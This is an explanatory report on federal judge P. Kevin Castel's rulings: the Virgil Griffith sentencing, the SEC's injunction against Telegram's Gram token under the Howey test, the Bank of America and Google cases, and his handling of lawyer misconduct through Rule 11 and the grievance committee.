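Griffith pleaded guilty in September 2021, just as his trial was about to start, so Castel had only the sentence left to decide. The maximum was 20 years. Under the plea deal, the recommended range was 63 to 78 months, according to CoinDesk's *Former Ethereum Developer Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5+ Years in Prison* (2022). Federal judges must consider such a range but may go above or below it.

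On April 12, 2022, Castel sentenced Griffith to 63 months in prison and fined him $100,000. The term was the bottom of the range and matched what the probation office, which investigates defendants for the court, had recommended. Griffith had already spent about ten months in jail, which counted toward the sentence.

The defense had asked for leniency. Griffith told Castel that he had "arrogantly and erroneously" believed he knew better than the U.S. authorities, his colleagues and his family, who had all tried to talk him out of the trip (Van Voris, 2022). His lawyer, Brian Klein, said that Griffith loved his country and had believed he was working for peace.

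Castel described Griffith as "obsessed" with North Korea and driven by ideology. Neither he nor Klein portrayed Griffith as motivated by money. But Klein offered Griffith's beliefs as a reason for mercy, while Castel apparently thought they made the offense more serious, perhaps because someone who breaks the law on principle may do it again.

Klein said afterward that he was disappointed with the sentence but pleased that Castel had acknowledged Griffith's talent and commitment to a productive life, according to the South China Morning Post's *US cryptocurrency expert Virgil Griffith jailed 63 months for helping North Korea*. A year earlier, Castel had counted Tony Hernández's talents against him.

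## Which civil cases did he handle, and how did he treat lawyers' misconduct?

In his best-known civil ruling before *Mata*, in March 2020, Castel stopped the messaging company Telegram from issuing a cryptocurrency for which investors had already paid $1.7 billion. He also oversaw the shareholder litigation over Bank of America's purchase of Merrill Lynch and a large group of antitrust suits against Google. He sat on the court committee that disciplines lawyers.

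### Telegram and the Gram

The brothers Pavel and Nikolai Durov founded Telegram, a messaging app, in 2013. Pavel paid nearly all its costs himself until 2018, and by 2020 it had about 300 million monthly users but no revenue. In 2017 Telegram began building a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly without a central copy. The blockchain would have its own currency, the Gram.

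In early 2018 Telegram sold 175 investment firms and wealthy individuals the right to receive future Grams. The first 81 buyers paid $850 million, at about $0.38 per Gram. Another 94 then paid the same total at about $1.33 per Gram. Together they bought 2.9 billion Grams, or 58 percent of the planned supply. Only 39 of the buyers were American, and they provided about a quarter of the money.

Telegram planned to deliver the Grams by the end of October 2019. On October 11 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sued Telegram and obtained a temporary order stopping the delivery (SEC, 2019). A company that offers securities to the public must first register them by filing a statement that tells investors about the business and its risks. Telegram had not done this. It relied on an exemption for private sales to accredited investors, who are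 supposed to be rich or expert enough to look after themselves.

Both sides agreed that the 2018 purchase contracts were securities. Telegram argued that once the blockchain was running, Grams would be a commodity that people could spend and that the buyers could resell freely. The SEC called the 175 buyers underwriters, meaning middlemen who buy from the issuer to sell to the public. On that view, the public would receive securities without the information that registration provides.

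### The Howey test

The legal definition of a security covers stocks, bonds and "investment contracts," a term the Supreme Court defined in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* in 1946. The Howey company sold small strips of orange grove and offered buyers a separate, optional contract under which it would tend the trees. The Court still treated the land and the service as a single scheme and held that the company was selling securities. Under the resulting test, an investment contract is an investment of money, in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profit, from the essential efforts of someone else. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Telegram Group Inc*, Castel (2020) considered the four parts in turn.

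Telegram did not dispute that the buyers had invested money.

In the Second Circuit, a common enterprise can exist if investors pool their money so that they gain or lose together, or if their fortunes are tied to the promoter's. Castel found that Telegram's sale met both tests. Telegram had pooled the $1.7 billion and was spending it on the blockchain and the messaging app, and all the buyers would suffer if the blockchain failed. Telegram would suffer too, since it would have to return the unspent money and its reputation would be badly damaged.

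The expectation of profit was more contentious. A person who buys something to use it is not making an investment in the legal sense, and Telegram said that the buyers wanted Grams as currency. Castel asked what a reasonable buyer in their position would have wanted, so the terms of the sale mattered more than anyone's private motives. Telegram's own pricing formula put a Gram at about $3.62 at launch, more than nine times what the first group had paid and almost three times what the second had. The first group could not resell any Grams until three months after launch, and had to wait 18 months to sell the last quarter of them. Castel thought that no rational person would tie up millions of dollars for that long to get a substitute for ordinary money. The second group, which had paid more, faced no such limits and could start selling earlier.

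Castel also had direct evidence from the buyers, one of which declared that it had bought Grams "with the aim of making a profit" and did not intend to use them. Each buyer had promised in its contract that it was not purchasing Grams to resell them, but Castel wrote that this "rings hollow" given the economics of the deal. He gave little weight to Telegram's public statement that "Grams won't help you get rich," which the company posted in January 2020, almost three months after the SEC sued.

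The last part of the test concerns whose work produces the profit. Telegram said it would not control the blockchain after launch, because users would run it. Castel looked instead at what Telegram had told the buyers in 2018. The contracts required Telegram to make reasonable efforts to build Gram wallets into its messaging app. Telegram had also reserved 4 percent of all Grams for its developers and barred them from selling for four years, which made most sense if they were going to keep working on the project. In January 2020 Telegram said it would launch the wallet separately from the app but might combine them later. Castel called this disclaimer equivocal.

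He then adapted a thought experiment from a 2019 law review article by M. Todd Henderson and Max Raskin. He imagined Telegram's whole team leaving for the British Virgin Islands, where the company is incorporated, right after launch and doing no more work. Grams would still exist, he wrote, but would probably lack the mass adoption that the buyers needed for their "expected huge profits." He distinguished Grams from a currency that a decentralized community of users runs for itself, which he thought would probably not be a security. The SEC did not claim that Bitcoin was a security.

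### Why Castel treated the sale and the resale as one scheme

Telegram's defense depended on separating the 2018 contracts from the Grams that the buyers would later receive and resell, which Castel refused to do. He wrote that the security was the whole set of contracts, expectations and understandings around the sale and distribution of Grams, and "not simply the Gram," which was little more than a string of characters. Similarly, the security in *Howey* was more than a row of orange trees.

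Castel applied the test to the scheme as of early 2018, when there were no Grams and the buyers depended entirely on Telegram to create them. He chose that date because, under Second Circuit precedent, a sale takes place when the parties commit themselves, even if they perform later. Telegram wanted him to examine Grams as they would be at launch, when people could spend them, but he noted that it would not necessarily have won even on that date.

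Telegram also lost its exemption as a result. The exemption does not cover a sale to people who are expected to pass the securities on to the public, even if they can look after themselves, as the 175 buyers could. Telegram had advertised the Gram as "the first mass market cryptocurrency," which it could not be if only those buyers held it. Castel concluded that Telegram had designed the discounts and selling restrictions to make sure that the buyers resold. This is probably the strongest part of his opinion, since Telegram's business plan would have failed if the buyers had kept their promise not to buy for resale.

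On March 24, 2020, Castel issued a preliminary injunction, which barred Telegram from delivering any Grams until the case was decided. The SEC had to make a substantial showing that it was likely to win and that there was a risk of future harm without an injunction. Unlike a private plaintiff, it did not have to show that the harm would be irreparable. Neither side called a live witness, so Castel relied on documents, depositions and a long list of agreed facts. The injunction came close to ending the case, because Telegram owed its buyers refunds if it did not deliver by April 30, a deadline the buyers had already extended by six months.

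### The injunction abroad

Telegram appealed the same day. Three days later it asked Castel to clarify whether the injunction covered only its contracts with American investors. It cited *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that limits American securities law to domestic transactions. Telegram, a foreign company, had signed most of the contracts abroad with foreigners.

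The SEC replied that *Morrison* did not help Telegram, because Grams would reach American investors through the original buyers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Court Grants Preliminary Injunction Against Telegram's Distribution of Tokens* (2020). Castel agreed on April 1. He reasoned that if the security was the whole scheme, the place where a foreign buyer had signed a contract was not decisive, because the later resales would probably involve Americans. Telegram offered to bar foreign buyers from reselling to Americans and to block American addresses from its wallet. Castel doubted that either measure would work, because the blockchain was designed to keep its users anonymous and an American could claim to live elsewhere.

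Castel was also annoyed about the timing of Telegram's request for clarification. The SEC had proposed the exact wording of the injunction on October 11, and Telegram had not objected to it or mentioned *Morrison* in opposing the injunction. He called the request "less than straightforward, to be polite." In a footnote he acknowledged that Telegram had raised the point in its answer to the complaint and could still argue it later in the case, though this was of limited use to Telegram because it had a deadline at the end of the month.

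### The objections and the settlement

The most detailed criticism came from Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who had opposed the case from the beginning. In a July speech, *Not Braking and Breaking*, Peirce (2020) argued that Castel had confused a contract to deliver an asset with the asset itself. In *Howey*, she said, the promoter had linked the land to the service contract. If a buyer later sold the land alone, the new owner would just have a row of orange trees. She saw no reason a usable token should be a security merely because the seller had acquired it in a securities transaction.

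Castel does not fully answer this in his opinion. He could say that the original buyers in *Howey* were the investors, while Telegram meant its buyers to pass the Grams on. But if a Gram alone is not a security, it is hard to say exactly what a member of the public would have been buying from those buyers, or when Grams would have stopped being part of the scheme.

Peirce was less persuasive when she said that Castel had not analyzed whether Telegram's work after launch was essential to the value of Grams. He discussed that at length, including in his British Virgin Islands example. Her complaint makes more sense as an objection to his focus on what buyers had reasonably expected in 2018 rather than what the network would actually have been like in 2020.

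She also asked whom the SEC had protected. The original buyers were sophisticated, and many of the people who would have used Grams lived outside the United States and had probably never looked to American law for protection. She pointed out that any successful blockchain network needs many users, yet the SEC had treated Telegram's plan for wide distribution as evidence of an illegal offering. Lara Shalov Mehraban, an SEC regional official, took the opposite view in the SEC's *Telegram to Return $1.2 Billion to Investors and Pay $18.5 Million Penalty* (2020), saying that the agency had protected ordinary investors from a flood of securities sold without full disclosure.

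Telegram abandoned the project and settled in June 2020, so the Second Circuit never ruled on Castel's reasoning. Without admitting or denying the SEC's allegations, Telegram agreed to pay an $18.5 million penalty and give up $1.224 billion, or 72 percent of what it had raised, with credit for whatever it repaid to the buyers. For three years it also had to notify the SEC before taking part in issuing any digital asset. According to Banking Dive (2020), Telegram said it saw "limited value in pursuing the court case further" and had already repaid more than $1.2 billion directly or as loans.

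Peirce had proposed giving new token networks three years to develop before anyone had to decide whether their tokens were securities. The SEC has since shown more interest in that idea. Its 2026 list of *Speeches and Statements* includes "Regulation Crypto Assets: A Token Safe Harbor," by its chairman, Paul Atkins.

### Bank of America and Google

Bank of America agreed to buy the investment bank Merrill Lynch in September 2008, and its shareholders approved the purchase that December. Merrill then reported a loss of more than $15 billion for the last quarter of the year. Shareholders sued, saying that Bank of America had concealed Merrill's growing losses and an agreement to let Merrill pay billions of dollars in bonuses. When companies ask shareholders to vote, they may not mislead them about anything a reasonable shareholder would consider important.

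Bank of America denied the accusations but agreed in 2012 to pay about $2.4 billion to settle the case, so no jury decided whether they were true. Castel approved the settlement in April 2013. A settlement like this needs a judge's approval because it binds many shareholders who had no part in negotiating it. The judge must find it fair, reasonable and adequate, which is much easier than deciding who was right.

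In 2021 a panel of federal judges sent Castel antitrust suits over Google's systems for buying and selling online advertising. The plaintiffs included publishers, advertisers and a group of states led by Texas. The panel combines related suits from around the country so that one judge can handle everything before trial.

Google asked Castel to dismiss the states' complaint, and in September 2022 he mostly refused. He let the main monopolization claims go forward, which required the states to prove that Google had monopoly power and had gained or kept it by excluding competitors instead of by offering a better product. He dismissed the claim that Google and Facebook had illegally conspired through a 2018 agreement on advertising auctions, because the states had not alleged facts that made a conspiracy plausible. The states' case returned to Texas in 2023, after Congress gave states more control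 over where their antitrust suits are heard, while the private suits stayed with Castel.

### Rule 11 and inherent power

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure is one of two main tools federal judges have against lawyers who mislead them. It applies to papers that a lawyer signs or files. A lawyer who presents a paper vouches, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law, that its factual claims have or will probably have evidence behind them, and that it has no improper purpose such as harassment or delay. Castel called this responsibility a "gatekeeping role" in *Mata v. Avianca*.

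A judge who suspects a violation can order the lawyer to "show cause," or explain why there should be no penalty. The penalty may go no further than needed to deter the lawyer and others from doing the same thing. The lawyer's firm normally shares responsibility. In choosing a penalty, judges consider whether the conduct was deliberate, whether it was part of a pattern, and how much time and money others spent because of it.

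A court's inherent power comes from its need to manage its own business and does not depend on a written rule. It covers conduct that Rule 11 does not, such as ignoring an order. A judge usually has to find bad faith before using it to penalize a lawyer, but the Second Circuit has allowed penalties for negligence or recklessness when the lawyer failed in a duty to the court and was not acting for the client's benefit.

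*Steeger v. JMS Cleaning Services*, a small copyright case in Castel's court, shows how the two tools differ. Paul Steeger sued a family-run office cleaning business for putting his photograph of a leaf on its website. The business had found the picture on a free download site, and similar ones cost about $12 to license. Steeger's lawyer, Richard Liebowitz, had filed more than 500 cases in the district in two years.

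Castel's colleague Denise Cote had ordered Liebowitz to notify the business of the first court conference, but he did not. He then asked her to postpone the conference because the business had not answered the suit, without mentioning that he had been in touch with its lawyers for months. The owner, who had not heard about the postponement, came to court. In *Steeger v. JMS Cleaning Services LLC* (Cote, 2018), she fined Liebowitz and his firm $10,000 on February 28 under both Rule 11 and her inherent power.

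Liebowitz asked her to reconsider. Under Rule 11, a judge acting on her own initiative cannot impose a fine unless she issued the order to show cause before the parties settled or the plaintiff dropped the case. The rule exists because a lawyer might not have agreed to settle if he had known a fine was coming. Liebowitz had told the court of a settlement "in principle" on January 24, two days before the order to show cause, but he did not drop the suit until February 22.

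Cote found it unclear whether the limit applied and did not decide the question. On March 14 she cut the fine to $2,000, based it on inherent power alone, and ordered Liebowitz to take four extra hours of ethics classes. He had also argued that any fine under inherent power must compensate the other side, but she rejected that because the Supreme Court decision he cited concerned awards of lawyers' fees, and this fine would go to the court. Although she reduced the fine, she wrote that his request repeated misleading statements and expressed no regret.

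The penalties did not change Liebowitz's behavior much. He filed about 1,280 cases in the district between 2017 and June 2020, more than any other lawyer, according to *Usherson v. Bandshell Artist Management* (Furman, 2020). In that opinion, Judge Jesse Furman called him one of the most frequently sanctioned lawyers in the district, and perhaps the most.

### The grievance committee

A fine addresses a lawyer's conduct in one case, while the court's Committee on Grievances decides whether the lawyer should continue to practice there. Under the Southern District of New York's *Local Civil Rule 1.5*, the chief judge appoints judges of the court to the committee and also appoints a panel of lawyers who can investigate complaints and prepare charges.

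Castel was on the committee in 2020 and had worked on its cases before that. He wrote *Opinion and Order* for the committee in a case where it had issued a 13-page statement of charges against a lawyer in March 2011. A chair would often write such an opinion, but Castel's signature does not prove that he was the chair.

The committee, chaired by Judge Katherine Polk Failla, charged Liebowitz in August 2020, and he responded in September. On November 30, its ten members, including Castel, unanimously suspended him from practicing in the Southern District of New York while the case continued, according to the order in *In re Liebowitz*. They kept the charges confidential but cited 19 formal sanctions and "scores of other admonishments and warnings" from judges around the country. Because none of this had stopped him, they thought he was very likely to offend again and that the public needed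 protection before a final decision. He was still entitled to an evidentiary hearing before a magistrate judge, but he could not advise anyone about a case in the district until the committee finished.
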